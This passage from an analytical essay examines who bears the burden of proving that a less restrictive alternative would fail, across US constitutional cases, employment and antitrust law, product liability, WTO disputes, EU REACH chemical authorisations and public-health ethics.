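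The Court took up cost more directly in *Burwell v. Hobby Lobby Stores* (2014). Federal rules required employers' health insurance to cover contraception, and the owners of a craft-store chain objected to four of the methods on religious grounds. Justice Alito, writing for five Justices, suggested that the government could pay for those methods. He accepted that cost may matter but said that the 1993 Act can sometimes require the government to spend money. The government had not estimated the coverage's cost per employee, so it had little basis for claiming that the cost was prohibitive.

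Justice Ginsburg asked in dissent what would limit this reasoning, since public money could replace almost any duty the law places on a private employer. The majority did not need to answer her because the government already had an arrangement for religious non-profit organisations, under which the insurer paid for contraception separately, and the Court held that it could extend something similar to these companies. Justice Kennedy, whose vote was necessary for the majority, stressed in a separate opinion that this option already existed. The decision is therefore good authority for requiring a party who objects that an alternative is too expensive to produce figures, but much weaker authority for requiring the government to create and fund a new programme.

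Even ignoring cost, few milder measures are exactly as effective as strict ones. Fallon (2007), in *Strict Judicial Scrutiny*, thought this problem was worst when a law can only reduce a risk, as with laws against terrorism and laws that protect children from sexual material.

Suppose a city faces a 10% chance of a terrorist attack. Searching every passenger at every station would cut the risk to 4%, and searching only those who set off a detector would cut it to 5%. If an alternative must be equally effective, the universal search is necessary, even if it means searching a thousand times as many people, because the milder search leaves the risk one percentage point higher. The result also depends on how the city states its goal, since both policies serve "public safety" but only the universal search achieves "a risk of 4%". Fallon observed that the Supreme Court had largely ignored this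 choice, and he raised the same difficulty about laws that protect children, asking "protecting how many children from precisely what?"

He proposed asking whether the extra reduction in risk justifies the extra intrusion. A court would compare the universal search with the detector, accept that the detector is slightly worse, and decide whether one percentage point is worth the additional searches. In *Wilgus*, for example, if the alternative had added only three people to a waiting list of over 4,000, it would still have been worse for the tribes, but by so little that a court might reasonably have preferred it.

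Fallon's approach turns the necessity test into a form of proportionality. The drawback is that this brings back judicial balancing, and by his own account the Court adopted strict scrutiny in the 1960s partly to avoid the appearance of balancing loosely. He replies that judges balance anyway. He found that they use the same words for at least three tests: one that permits infringements only to avert catastrophe or something near it, one that looks for forbidden motives, and one that only gives the right slightly more weight. Balancing openly at least requires a judge to say how much extra safety the restriction provides.

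Balancing does not always help the challenger, either. If the attack would kill a million people, a difference of one percentage point in its probability represents 10,000 expected deaths, and the universal search starts to look reasonable. Whenever the possible harm is very large, even a small and doubtful difference in risk can outweigh a great deal of ordinary liberty, so much depends on how good the evidence for that difference is.

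### What proof is enough

At a minimum, courts require evidence that officials considered the alternatives. In *Warsoldier v. Woodford* (2005), a California prison punished a Native American prisoner for refusing to cut his hair, which his religion allowed him to do only when a loved one died. The Ninth Circuit, another federal appeals court, held that the prison could not meet its burden unless it had actually considered and rejected milder measures before adopting the rule. The prison had not shown that it did so, and it could not explain why women's prisons in the same state managed without such a rule.

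This requirement is easy to meet and easy to check, because it depends only on whether officials looked at the options. But it is only indirect evidence of necessity. A prison could consider an alternative carefully and reject it for bad reasons, or adopt a necessary rule without any thought. Consideration works best as a minimum requirement, because a party that never examined the alternatives is unlikely to know that they would fail.

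In *McCullen v. Coakley* (2014), the Supreme Court looked for evidence that Massachusetts had actually tried less restrictive measures. The state had made it a crime to stand within 35 feet of the entrance to an abortion clinic, with a few exceptions, such as for patients and staff. People who wanted to talk quietly with women on their way in challenged the law. The state said it had tried other laws against obstruction and harassment without success, but it could not name a single prosecution under them in at least 17 years. The Court held that the state had not seriously tried the measures it already had, or shown that it had considered methods that worked in other places. It also held that the state could not justify the buffer zone on the ground that it was easier to enforce.

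The Massachusetts law treated all speakers alike whatever they said, so the Court applied only intermediate scrutiny, but the state still had to show that measures burdening substantially less speech would fail. Trying an alternative gives better evidence than predicting its failure, provided the attempt is serious. In *Playboy*, more than a year of blocking on request did not settle whether it worked, because subscribers might not have heard of it. A state can try prosecutions at a clinic for a year and change course if they fail, but it cannot run that kind of trial where one failure would be a disaster.

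Where nobody can run a trial, governments often turn to research. In *Brown*, California conceded that it could not show a direct causal link between violent games and harm to children, but argued that the legislature could draw its own conclusion from conflicting studies. Justice Scalia replied that the state bore the risk of uncertainty, so "ambiguous proof will not suffice". The studies found correlations with small effects, such as children making louder noises in the few minutes after a violent game, and one of the state's own experts had found similar effects from cartoons. This evidence concerned whether the games did harm, a question that comes before any comparison of alternatives, but the Court applied the same rule that doubt counts against the state.

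Breyer dissented here too. He thought judges lacked the expertise to decide which researchers were right and should therefore accept a legislature's reasonable reading of the evidence. That would have reversed the effect of the burden, because the government would win whenever studies conflict, instead of losing as it would under Scalia's approach.

A year before *Brown*, the Court accepted a prediction on weaker evidence. *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010) concerned a law against supporting foreign terrorist groups. A group of Americans wanted to teach members of the Kurdistan Workers' Party, which the United States had listed as a terrorist organisation, to use international law to settle disputes peacefully. They argued that Congress did not need to ban support for purely peaceful activities. Chief Justice Roberts, writing for six Justices, answered that such support could free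 resources for violence, give the group legitimacy, and help it use negotiations to stall. He relied on a finding by Congress and a statement from a State Department official, and he held that the government did not need hard proof that this particular training would lead to attacks.

Breyer, again dissenting, found no real evidence that teaching people to petition the United Nations would help them commit terrorism. His objection has force, since a chain of things that could happen will support almost any prediction. The majority was lenient partly because the threat was grave, but Roberts also gave other reasons. The relevant information was hard to obtain, and Congress and the executive had both the expertise and the constitutional responsibility for foreign affairs. The law also left people free to praise the group or argue for its cause independently. A party without such public responsibility,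 such as an AI developer, could not rely on much of this reasoning merely because the danger it described was grave.

Roberts later counted the case among the rare ones in which a restriction on speech had survived strict scrutiny. He added another in *Williams-Yulee*, where he wrote for a majority of five. Florida had no studies showing that its ban on personal fundraising preserved public confidence in judges, and Roberts said that such an interest does not lend itself to documentary proof. The Court instead explained why the main alternative would fail. The candidate had proposed that judges step aside from cases involving their donors. Roberts replied that some courts have too few judges for this to work, and that a litigant could give money to a judge to get him off a case. Contribution limits would not help either if the damage came from a judge asking in person, whatever the amount.

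He also held that a rule must be "narrowly tailored, not 'perfectly tailored'". Justice Scalia objected in dissent that the state had offered no evidence that the ban would improve public trust. Under the standard Scalia had set in *Brown*, Florida should have lost. *Wilgus* is a stronger example of a government meeting its burden, because the court could count the eagles and the requests instead of relying on a plausible account of how people would behave.

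## Where other laws place the burden

Strict scrutiny makes the government prove that a milder law would fail. Other laws also compare a measure with its alternatives, but many put the burden on someone else, such as the person who suffered the harm or a private party seeking permission to do something dangerous.

| Area of law | Who acts | Who names the alternative | Who bears the burden of persuasion on it |
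|---|---|---|---|
| US free speech (strict scrutiny) | A government that restricts speech | The challenger | The government |
| US employment discrimination | An employer that screens applicants or staff | The claimant | The claimant |
| US antitrust (rule of reason) | Businesses that restrain competition | The claimant | The claimant |
| US product liability, in many states | A manufacturer that sells a dangerous design | The injured person | The injured person |
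| World trade law | A state that restricts imports or services | The complaining state | The defending state |
| US criminal law (necessity defence) | A person who broke the law to avoid a harm | Usually the prosecution, by pointing to a lawful way out | The accused in federal cases, though some states differ |
| US wetland permits | A developer who wants to fill a wetland | The applicant, though officials can add others | The applicant |
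| EU chemicals authorisation | A firm that wants to use a listed substance | The applicant, though outsiders can add others | The applicant |

### Claimants who must prove the alternative

In US employment law, an employer can prove "business necessity" without ruling out any alternative. Suppose a warehouse hires only people who can lift 40 kilograms, which excludes most of the women who apply. Under the Civil Rights Act of 1991, a rejected applicant must first prove that the rule has this effect. The employer must then prove that the rule is related to the job and consistent with business necessity, perhaps by showing that its staff regularly lift boxes that heavy. If it succeeds, the applicant can still win by proving that another practice would serve the employer just as well and exclude fewer women, and that the employer refuses to adopt it. She might propose a 25-kilogram test and hoists,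 but she would lose if the evidence left it unclear whether the hoists could keep up with the orders, because the burden of proof at this stage is hers.

Congress thought about these burdens when it passed the Act. Two years earlier, in *Wards Cove Packing v. Atonio*, the Supreme Court had made employees disprove the employer's justification. Congress moved that burden to the employer but left the claimant to prove the alternative. The likeliest reason comes from *Albemarle Paper v. Moody* (1975), in which the Court treated a workable and less discriminatory test as evidence that the employer's own test was a pretext. The alternative is then part of an accusation, which the accuser normally has to prove. This explains less than it seems to, because a claimant can win such a case without showing any bad motive. (A presidential order of April 2025 told federal agencies to give these claims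 low priority, but it did not repeal the statute.)

Antitrust law has a similar sequence. Under the rule of reason, which covers business agreements that may help or harm competition, the claimant first proves a substantial harm to competition. The defendant then shows that the agreement has a competitive benefit. The claimant must then show that less harmful means could reasonably achieve that benefit. The Supreme Court set out these steps in *Ohio v. American Express* (2018), a challenge to contracts that stopped shops from steering customers towards cheaper credit cards. The states that sued failed at the first step, so the Court never considered alternatives.

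The Supreme Court considered less restrictive alternatives in *NCAA v. Alston* (2021), where college athletes challenged limits on education-related benefits such as postgraduate scholarships and paid internships. The NCAA, which governs college sport, said the limits kept college sport distinct from professional sport, and that fans valued the difference. The trial court found that colleges could offer far more of these benefits without losing that distinction, and the Supreme Court unanimously agreed. The NCAA objected that the trial court had in effect made it use the least restrictive means available. Justice Gorsuch accepted that antitrust law imposes no such duty. Like Justice Blackmun in the Illinois ballot case, he worried that a clever lawyer can nearly always imagine a milder rule. But the athletes had proved that substantially milder rules would achieve the NCAA's purpose, and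 its limits were much stricter than necessary.

Antitrust courts give businesses this latitude because they fear deterring useful cooperation. Companies might never start a joint venture if a judge could undo it whenever a slightly less restrictive arrangement was possible. The claimant therefore has to prove that a less restrictive alternative exists and that it differs more than marginally from the agreement.

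Product liability is closer to the case of an AI developer, because it concerns private firms that expose people to physical danger. Under the American Law Institute's influential 1998 restatement of product liability law, a design is defective if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the foreseeable risks and omitting it made the product unreasonably dangerous. The injured person must prove this but doesn't need to build a prototype, since an expert can testify that the manufacturer could have adopted the alternative when it sold the product.

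One of the restatement's examples is a toy gun that fires hard pellets fast enough to hurt a child. Guns that fire water or soft balls would be reasonable alternatives. But if a court thinks buyers care so much about realism that only other hard-pellet guns count as alternatives, no safer alternative remains. The same problem arose with the eagle feathers in *Wilgus*, where the definition of the government's goal largely decided which alternatives could satisfy it.

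California puts the burden on the manufacturer. In *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), a man who had been operating a high-lift loader on uneven ground was hurt by falling timber and argued that the machine should have had stabilising arms and a protective canopy. California's Supreme Court held that once an injured person shows that the design caused the injury, the manufacturer must prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. That comparison includes the feasibility and cost of a safer design. The court's main reason was that manufacturers hold most of the technical evidence.

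That is a good reason to make manufacturers disclose what they know, but it does not fully justify giving them the burden of persuasion. Claimants can obtain a manufacturer's test records before trial, and if nobody tested the safer design, the manufacturer may know little more than they do. California's rule must then rest on a view about who should bear the loss when the evidence is uncertain. A firm that chose the design and profited from it is a reasonable candidate, but other states have decided that a firm should not pay for an accident unless someone proves that it could have used a safer design.

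### Trade disputes between states

Members of the World Trade Organization may restrict trade when this is necessary to protect public morals or human health. A state that relies on such an exception must justify its measure. In *US – Gambling* (2005), the WTO's Appellate Body held that the state must first make a reasonable case that the measure is necessary, but need not rule out every conceivable alternative at that stage. If the complaining state then proposes an alternative, the defending state must show either that its own measure is still necessary or that the alternative is not "reasonably available".

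The burden is divided much as it is in *Ashcroft*. The main difference is that a defending state has more ways to reject an alternative. It can show that the proposal is merely theoretical, too expensive or too difficult technically. The alternative must also achieve the level of protection that the state has chosen, so a complainant cannot win by proposing slightly less protection in return for much freer trade. This is partly because WTO members agreed to open their markets while keeping the right to decide how much danger their people should face.

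In the gambling case, Antigua and Barbuda challenged American laws against online betting. A panel ruled against the United States partly because it had not tried to negotiate with Antigua before keeping the ban. The Appellate Body disagreed because the outcome of negotiations is uncertain, which leaves no definite measure to compare with the ban. The United States still lost part of the case because it could not show that it applied the ban equally to American companies that took remote bets on horse races.

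*Brazil – Retreaded Tyres* (2007) concerned Brazil's ban on imports of retreaded tyres, which wear out sooner than new ones and add to waste heaps where mosquitoes breed and fires can start. The European Communities proposed that Brazil instead manage the waste better, by putting old tyres in landfill, storing them, burning them in cement kilns or recycling them. The Appellate Body accepted that landfill, storage and burning carried dangers of their own, and that recycling was expensive and could deal with only some of the waste.

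The Appellate Body also accepted that Brazil already used some of these methods alongside the ban. It reasoned that replacing one part of a combined policy with another could weaken the whole. Justice Kennedy had resisted that kind of argument in *Ashcroft*, because almost any restriction adds something to a milder measure. The WTO's approach protects more people from mosquitoes, but it also makes a ban easier to defend whenever the state can describe it as part of a larger programme. Brazil lost for an unrelated reason. It had let in retreaded tyres from neighbouring countries, and its courts had let in used tyres from elsewhere, so the ban fell unfairly on some exporters.

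### People who ask for an exception

A person who breaks the law to avoid a greater harm can sometimes plead necessity. In *United States v. Bailey* (1980), several prisoners who had escaped from a jail in Washington, D.C., said they had fled fires, threats and beatings by guards. They were free for between one month and about three and a half months before the police recaptured them. The Supreme Court held that the defence fails if there was a reasonable, legal alternative to breaking the law. Even if the escape had been necessary, staying away might not have been, so the prisoners also had to offer evidence of a genuine attempt to surrender once the immediate danger had passed. Because they offered no such evidence, the jury did not need to consider the defence.

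*Bailey* concerned the burden of production, that is, whether the prisoners had offered enough evidence for a jury to consider their defence. In *Dixon v. United States* (2006), the Court placed the burden of persuasion for duress, a related defence, on the accused. She said her boyfriend had threatened her into buying guns illegally, and she had to prove duress by a preponderance of the evidence. Some states instead make the prosecution disprove necessity beyond reasonable doubt once the accused has raised it.

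The federal rule is easier to meet than it sounds, because an escaped prisoner only has to account for the choices open to one person on particular days, and he knows better than anyone what he tried. A government defending a general law has a harder time proving that no alternative existed, because there are so many policies it could have chosen. The law already treats escape as wrong, so the burden falls on the person who claims to be an exception.

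American wetland law applies the same reasoning to a planned harm. A developer needs a permit to fill a federally protected wetland, and officials must refuse it if a practicable alternative would do less damage to the aquatic environment without causing serious environmental harm of another kind. Even an applicant whose project needs to be near water, such as a marina, must show that no such alternative exists. If the project does not need to be near water, as with a restaurant, a federal regulation, 40 CFR 230.10(a)(3), presumes that other sites are available and would do less damage unless the applicant clearly demonstrates otherwise. Offering some evidence, which would be enough under Idaho's rule on presumptions, does not meet that standard.

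Whether an alternative is practicable depends on cost, existing technology and logistics in light of the project's overall purpose, so an applicant need not consider sites that would ruin the project. Officials decide for themselves what that purpose is, because a developer could otherwise define it so narrowly, for example as "a restaurant overlooking this marsh", that no other site would qualify.

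The timing of the comparison can matter as much as the purpose. In *Bersani v. EPA* (1988), a developer wanted to build a shopping mall on a swamp in Massachusetts. Another site had been available when the developer began looking, but a competitor had since acquired it. A federal appeals court let the Environmental Protection Agency count that site as an available alternative, because a developer should consider less damaging sites while it can still choose them. Otherwise, a developer could commit to the wetland, wait until the other sites were gone, and then truthfully say it had no alternative.

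### Permission to use dangerous chemicals

The European Union's chemicals regulation, REACH, shows most fully what happens when a firm must prove necessity before exposing others to a danger. Public authorities first list a substance as one "of very high concern", for example because it causes cancer. After a set date, firms may sell or use it only with permission from the European Commission, the EU's executive, unless an exemption or a transitional rule covers them.

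A firm can get permission by showing that it adequately controls the risk. If it can't, Article 60(4) allows permission only if the benefits to society outweigh the risk and no suitable alternative exists. These are the proportionality and necessity tests from the bridge example. The firm must satisfy both, so the Commission must refuse permission if a suitable alternative is available, however large the benefits are.

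Every applicant must submit an analysis of alternatives. A firm that coats aircraft landing gear with chromium to prevent corrosion, for example, must explain what the coating has to do and consider other coatings and techniques that could replace it. For each alternative, it assesses the risks and whether switching would be technically and economically feasible. It also reports any relevant research it is doing or planning. The European Chemicals Agency (ECHA) then consults the public, and two expert committees give opinions, one on the risks and the other on the economic case and the alternatives. A competitor that sells a safer coating can take part in the consultation and has a commercial reason to submit evidence that the applicant would prefer to leave out.

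A dispute about paint clarified how much an applicant has to prove. In 2013, DCC Maastricht applied to keep selling two lead chromate pigments, a yellow and a red, which are bright and durable but also carcinogenic and harmful to reproduction. The company listed uses from cranes and steel bridges to road markings. Two member states and Norway replied that they did not use these pigments in yellow road paint, and one of those member states had banned them from road markings 20 years earlier. The Commission granted permission in 2016 for cases where only these pigments could provide the performance needed. Sweden challenged the permission in the EU's General Court, which annulled it in March 2019 (case T-837/16).

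The Commission appealed to the Court of Justice of the European Union and largely lost in *Commission v Sweden* (2021). It agreed that applicants must prove there are no alternatives, but argued that the General Court had demanded an impossible level of proof, since new information can upset any scientific assessment. The Court of Justice replied that the General Court had not required certainty. The Commission may give permission if the remaining uncertainties are "negligible" and it has examined enough reliable evidence in detail. It must refuse if the applicant has not met its burden of proof.

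The Court put no figure on "negligible", but the standard is clearly stricter than "more likely than not". If the evidence showed a 60% chance that every alternative to a pigment would fail, an American civil court would normally treat that failure as proved, but an applicant under REACH would lose.

The Commission had also tried to address its doubts by attaching conditions to the permission. Firms could use the pigments only where no alternative would work, and the customers who used them had to send ECHA detailed proof of their need by June 2017, nine months after the decision. The Court held that the first condition added no restriction, because it repeated what the regulation already required. The second required evidence of necessity only after the Commission had granted permission, but the Commission should have established necessity before granting it.

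### Alternatives that work slightly less well

The Commission acknowledged that other pigments were on the market but had rejected them because they performed less well than lead chromates. It argued that it was entitled to accept no loss of performance. The Court said such a threshold would be unlawful. REACH aims to replace dangerous substances, and few would be replaced if the substitute had to match them in every respect.

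In *Ashcroft*, an alternative counted against the government only if it was at least as effective as the law. The burden is heavier under REACH, because an alternative can defeat an application even if it is somewhat worse. The judgment allows some loss of performance but doesn't say how much, so it is still uncertain whether, for instance, a road marking that needs repainting every three years is a suitable substitute for one that lasts five.

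The threshold also affects which alternatives firms will develop. An official quoted in the Swedish Chemicals Agency's *The Court of Justice of the European Union supports Sweden* (2019) welcomed the General Court's judgment as good for companies already working on less dangerous products. If any loss of performance were enough to keep the old pigment on the market, a company that invested in a safer one could find that customers had no reason to switch.

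### One application for 1,590 factories

The next important case concerned chromium trioxide, a carcinogen used for hard, corrosion-resistant coatings. In 2015, applicants including the German company Lanxess sought permission to use it on behalf of a whole supply chain. The European Parliament objected in 2019, but the Commission granted it anyway in 2020, and the Parliament sued. The judgment in *Parliament v Commission* (C-144/21) appears in Danish in the University of Copenhagen's *MRF 2023.94* (2023), with a commentary describing how the Parliament achieved in court roughly what it had failed to achieve politically.

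The evidence of risk was thin. The applicants estimated that 1,590 sites in the EU used the substance for one type of plating, but they had measured workers' exposure at only 23 companies, fewer than 2%. The sites differed in their buildings, ventilation and degree of automation, so results from one were a poor guide to exposure at another. The Commission argued that nobody could expect data from more than 1,500 sites. The Court accepted this but still required representative data, and it added that the burden of proof is no lighter for larger applications. A lighter burden would let firms provide less proof when they wanted to expose more people.

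The evidence on alternatives had a similar weakness. ECHA's economic committee agreed that, overall, there seemed to be no suitable substitute. But the application covered so many products that the committee could not rule out that firms had already found a substitute for a limited number of uses, or soon would. The Commission therefore allowed chromium trioxide only for uses that required one of its "key functionalities", such as hardness or resistance to corrosion.

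The Court rejected this for several reasons. A product's need to resist corrosion does not show that only chromium trioxide can protect it. The list appeared to include everything the substance does in these uses, so it excluded nothing. It also did not specify how hard a surface had to be or how long it had to resist corrosion, so each factory could set its own requirements and then conclude that it had no alternative.

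The Commission's best argument was that assessing every product separately could mean thousands or even millions of assessments, depending on the detail required. It said ECHA could not cope and would have to regulate fewer substances, so industry might move to other chemicals that nobody had studied properly. The Court answered that limited capacity does not justify a less thorough assessment, and that competitiveness alone cannot justify a use that is not strictly necessary. This is a fair reading of the regulation, but it does not address the Commission's prediction. A demanding test for a few listed substances could make people less safe overall if it takes up time that officials would have spent on others.

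The European Commission's *European Court of Justice Judgment in Case C-144/21* (2025), a set of questions and answers for companies, offers a compromise by letting applicants group products that need similar performance instead of assessing each one separately. An inspector must be able to tell which group each product belongs to, and applicants must justify both the function and the level of performance. A firm that says its customers would not accept a substitute must provide solid evidence, including what it did to persuade them. By May 2025, the Commission had found 12 pending applications inadequate, mostly because they did not justify the function or the level of performance.

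### What happens while nobody has decided

Neither annulment by itself stopped the use of the substance, because under REACH a firm that applies in time may keep using a substance until the Commission decides. When a court annuls a permission, the application becomes undecided again and the conditions attached to the permission disappear. In the lead chromate case, the General Court had believed that annulment would stop the sales. The Court of Justice corrected this in 2021 and kept the annulled permission in force until the Commission made a new decision, because the permission at least limited sales to 2,100 tonnes of the yellow pigment and 900 tonnes of the red a year.

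In the chromium case, the Court kept the permission in force for no more than a year, partly because the permission might cover uses for which safer alternatives existed. The European Commission had still not made a new decision when that year ended in April 2024. It explained in May 2025 that the companies covered by the application could therefore continue to use chromium trioxide and were no longer bound by the permission's conditions on monitoring and exposure. The applicants had failed to prove necessity, yet their customers were still using the substance two years after the judgment. A burden of proof determines who loses when somebody makes a decision. Until then, the outcome depends on what the law allows, and a firm that may continue has little reason to want a quick decision.

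Refusals have also been rare, but the reason is unclear. The Commission may have been lenient, which would fit with its two defeats in court. Hunter (2021), in *Legal trouble brings chemical burns for European Commission*, an article for an environmental campaign group, called the Commission's attitude to toxic chemicals "permissive". But firms with a weak case may have switched to an alternative without applying, in which case the burden of proof had an effect that the refusal statistics don't show.

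The legal test looks settled for now. The Commission had planned a general revision of REACH, but its internal scrutiny board rejected a first version in September 2025. In April 2026 the responsible commissioner announced that no proposal would follow. According to the National Law Review's *Commission Officially Sets Aside Plans for a Full Revision of REACH* (2026), changes to the authorisation procedure appear to have been dropped, although the Commission may still amend the technical annexes. El Español's *Europa aparca su gran reforma de los químicos* (2026) confirmed in September that the regulation remained fully in force.

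For chromium, however, the burden may soon move. REACH also lets the EU restrict a substance directly if the authorities show that it poses an unacceptable risk. In 2025, ECHA proposed replacing the need for individual permission to use chromium trioxide and related substances with a general ban. The ban would exempt listed types of use that stay within set limits on worker exposure and emissions. Haufe's *EU-Kommission aktualisiert Restrictions Roadmap* reports that the Commission expects ECHA's final opinions during 2026. If the EU adopts the proposal, a plating firm whose use is on the list will have to respect the limits but will no longer have to prove that it has no alternative.

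## The burden of moral proof in public-health ethics

Strict scrutiny and the EU's chemicals rules assign the burden of proof by law, and a court can overturn a decision that ignores it. Some writers on public-health ethics argue for a similar burden on moral grounds alone. In *Public Health Ethics*, Childress, Faden and colleagues (2002) proposed five conditions for a policy that promotes health at the expense of another value, such as liberty, privacy or justice. The policy must be effective, proportionate and necessary, it must infringe the other value as little as possible, and officials must justify it publicly.

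"Public Health Ethics: Mapping the Terrain" discusses the burden under its necessity condition. It holds that overriding a value such as liberty can be right, but that a policy that does so gives us a strong reason to look for a less troubling one. Anyone who still wants to use force has "the burden of moral proof", which means having a "good faith belief, for which they can give supportable reasons", that force is necessary.

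### Vouchers or detention

Their example is tuberculosis, which takes months to treat. Patients who stop early may stay ill and infect others. A health department could reward patients for finishing treatment or lock them up until they finish. If the two policies are otherwise equal, the rewards take priority.

Suppose that 60 of a city's 300 tuberculosis patients stop treatment early each year. The city's health director wants to detain anyone who misses two weeks of pills, and a nurse suggests grocery vouchers for those who keep taking them. To justify detention, the director would have to do the following:

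1. Show that detention will probably protect public health. This is less obvious than it looks. Gostin (2008), in *Public Health*, argued that voluntary measures are more likely to win the cooperation of people at risk, and people with a bad cough may avoid a clinic that could lock them up.
2. Show that the probable benefits outweigh the harm, including the patients' lost freedom and wages.
3. Give good reasons for thinking that vouchers would not be enough. Interviews might show that most patients stopped because of severe side effects, which free groceries would not change.
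4. Make the detention as mild as possible, for example by confining people at home where that is safe.
5. Explain the policy to the public, including the patients, with reasons they could in principle accept.

The third step may be easier than it seems, because Childress and colleagues say that in many contexts officials need not try the milder measure and watch it fail. Others are stricter. NCCHPP (2016), a Canadian centre for public-health policy, quotes the ethicist Ross Upshur's rule that more coercive methods are allowed only after less coercive ones have failed. In a factsheet on tuberculosis, the World Health Organization (WHO, 2011) called involuntary isolation a very last resort, for rare cases in which all efforts to engage the patient have failed. It added that a patient who refuses treatment has probably had too little counselling or support. According to TB Alert's *New TB ethics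 guidance from WHO*, later guidance also opposes isolating patients before exhausting every option for helping them keep to treatment.

The stricter rule works well for individual patients, since the director can offer someone vouchers this month and reconsider next month. It works much less well in a fast-moving outbreak, because many people could catch the disease while officials wait for the milder measure to fail.

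### Supportable reasons and proof

Childress and colleagues say in a note that some of their conditions are quite similar to those of strict scrutiny. Both approaches put the burden on whoever infringes the protected interest, but the moral test requires only supportable reasons, which are less than proof. If the director has his interviews and the nurse has an equally good report from a city where vouchers worked, the director would lose under strict scrutiny because the evidence is evenly balanced. Under the moral test, he seems to have met his burden on necessity, because he sincerely believes that detention is necessary and can give supportable reasons, but the nurse could meet the same test for the opposite view.

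So the burden of moral proof looks closer to a legal burden of production, plus a requirement of sincerity. The government in *Playboy* could probably have met it, since the low demand for free blocking was a supportable reason to think that blocking on request did not work.

The sincerity requirement would exclude a director who chose detention because it was easier to run and looked for reasons afterwards. Outsiders will find it hard to tell whether he did this. Childress and colleagues suggest, in discussing paternalism, that consistency across cases can guard against rationalisation and bad faith. To apply that check here, one could ask the director whether he would detain people with other infectious diseases on equally good evidence.

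No court enforces these conditions, so the director answers to the public. Gostin, who co-wrote the 2002 paper with nine others, described transparency as the only safeguard when inaction could be disastrous and needless action could be draconian. Officials must be willing to justify restrictions and to admit when new evidence gives reason to reconsider them.

But the public may not be an impartial judge. WHO (2017) noted that tuberculosis falls most heavily on groups such as migrants, refugees and prisoners. A majority might readily accept detaining people it rarely meets. The requirement that patients themselves be able, in principle, to accept the reasons is meant to prevent this, but nobody is responsible for deciding whether they could.

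Even so, another note in Childress and colleagues calls the condition probably the most controversial of the five and reports that some of the ten authors thought the word "necessity" too strong. Whatever the word, the condition is meant to stop a policy from passing merely because it works and does more good than harm.

### What "necessary" can mean

Allen and Selgelid (2017), in *Necessity and least infringement conditions in public health ethics*, argue that "necessary" cannot mean "the only possible way" to reach a goal, because hardly any policy would pass that test. In the tuberculosis example, both detention and incentives are ways to reach the goal. On their account, a policy is necessary when no equally effective alternative is less morally objectionable. Such a policy is also the least infringing of the equally effective options, so the necessity and least infringement conditions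 are logically equivalent.

Allen and Selgelid reject the idea that necessity and least infringement can be kept apart by having necessity select the kind of measure and least infringement set its degree. They argue that kind and degree are hard to separate. A 1,000,000% tax on sugary drinks would raise the price of one to about $30,000, which amounts to a ban. A kind of measure that is usually milder can also be worse in a particular case. A 20% tax applied only in the poorest districts might be so unfair that a nationwide ban would infringe less overall.

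If they are right, the director has to compare hospital detention, home detention, daily visits from a nurse and vouchers together, rather than first establishing that the city needs some form of detention and then settling the details. He also needs reasons for rejecting every milder option that would work equally well.

On this reading, though, the necessity condition covers fewer cases, because it compares only equally effective policies. If detention would get 290 of the 300 patients through treatment and vouchers would get 280 through, the condition does not determine which is better. The director would have to argue that ten more completed treatments are worth the loss of liberty, which is a question of proportionality. Fallon found the same difficulty in strict scrutiny when policies differ in effectiveness.

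### Trans fats and the cost of waiting

Allen and Selgelid tested these ideas on a dispute about trans fats, which are linked to heart disease. Several American states and cities had banned artificial trans fats from restaurant food. Resnik (2010), in *Trans Fat Bans and Human Freedom*, argued that governments should ban foods only on substantial scientific evidence, and only when milder policies such as education and labelling are likely to be ineffective. He thought a combination of milder policies might work as well as a ban, but accepted that nobody yet knew. He concluded that governments should wait for better evidence.

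James Wilson and Angus Dawson replied that many people would very probably die while governments waited, and that Resnik had not shown why the loss of choice mattered more. They also accused him of counting liberty twice, first when he weighed costs against benefits and again when he asked for the least restrictive policy.

Allen and Selgelid reject the charge of double counting. A plant needs enough water but not too much, and nobody would say that these two conditions give water too much importance. They also think Wilson and Dawson misread necessity as a search for the best balance of benefits and costs. Suppose education produces 10 units of benefit at a moral cost of 1, and quarantine produces 20 units at a cost of 10. Education has the better ratio, but it does only half as much good, so necessity does not require officials to prefer it. Necessity also does not take account of deaths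 from delay, because choosing between equally effective policies involves no loss of benefit.

But the dispute did expose a gap, because the condition gives no guidance when nobody knows whether the alternative is equally effective. Allen and Selgelid argue that if infringing liberty needs a justification, so does a delay that costs lives. They add that people who claim a milder policy would work as well should offer evidence, because otherwise a critic could hold up an important policy just by saying that something gentler might work. They conclude that the framework should not put the burden of proof on either side. Koplin and Selgelid (2015), in *Burden of Proof in Bioethics*, had similarly concluded that decision-makers must choose the policy with the best reasons behind it.

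The point about critics does not require neutrality, because courts can deal with it by making challengers name a plausible alternative while leaving the burden of persuasion on the government. The point about delay is more serious. Justice Brennan's argument in *Speiser* depended on which mistake is worse, so if people die because a ban is wrongly delayed, the same reasoning might favour the ban.

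It is also hard to stay neutral for long, since on any given day a ban is either in force or not. *Putting the Burden of Proof in Its Place* (2008) argues that one-sided burdens of proof are legitimate in law and formal debate, but that when people reason together, everyone generally owes reasons for their claims. Health officials work partly in each of these settings. They should want reasons from everyone, but like judges they may have to decide before the inquiry is finished.

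Allen and Selgelid suggest grading policies by how far they meet each condition, including how confident one can be that they do, rather than simply passing or failing them. Doubt about labelling would then count somewhat for or against a ban without deciding the matter. Ties would be rare, but the result would depend heavily on how much weight officials gave to liberty compared with lives.

Later evidence partly supports each side. A 2015 modelling study of England, *Potential of trans fats policies to reduce socioeconomic inequalities in mortality*, estimated that a full ban could halve people's intake of trans fats, and that better labelling, with the voluntary recipe changes it prompted, would be at most half as effective. But the bans Resnik discussed covered only restaurants. Under one assumption about who eats out, the study estimated that a restaurant ban would have about 40% of a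 full ban's effect for the richest fifth of the population and 20% for the poorest. Labelling might therefore work as well as a restaurant ban, though the English figures may not apply to American diets.

With these figures, the case for a full ban also depends on how effective an alternative has to be. Under Allen and Selgelid's reading of necessity, only an equally effective alternative counts against the ban, so a policy half as effective would not. But Resnik would allow a ban only if milder policies are likely to be ineffective, and a policy half as effective as the ban is hardly ineffective.

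### Which freedoms count

People can also disagree about which of two policies restricts freedom less. *Qualitative and quantitative interpretations of the least restrictive means* (Byskov, 2019) distinguishes between counting the options a policy removes and asking whether it removes valuable ones. Byskov reads the "intervention ladder" of the Nuffield Council on Bioethics, a British advisory body, as an example of counting. Doing nothing is on the bottom rung, followed by information, incentives, fines and finally the removal of choice. The higher a policy is on the ladder, the stronger the justification it needs. In the tuberculosis case, vouchers are near the middle and detention is at the top.

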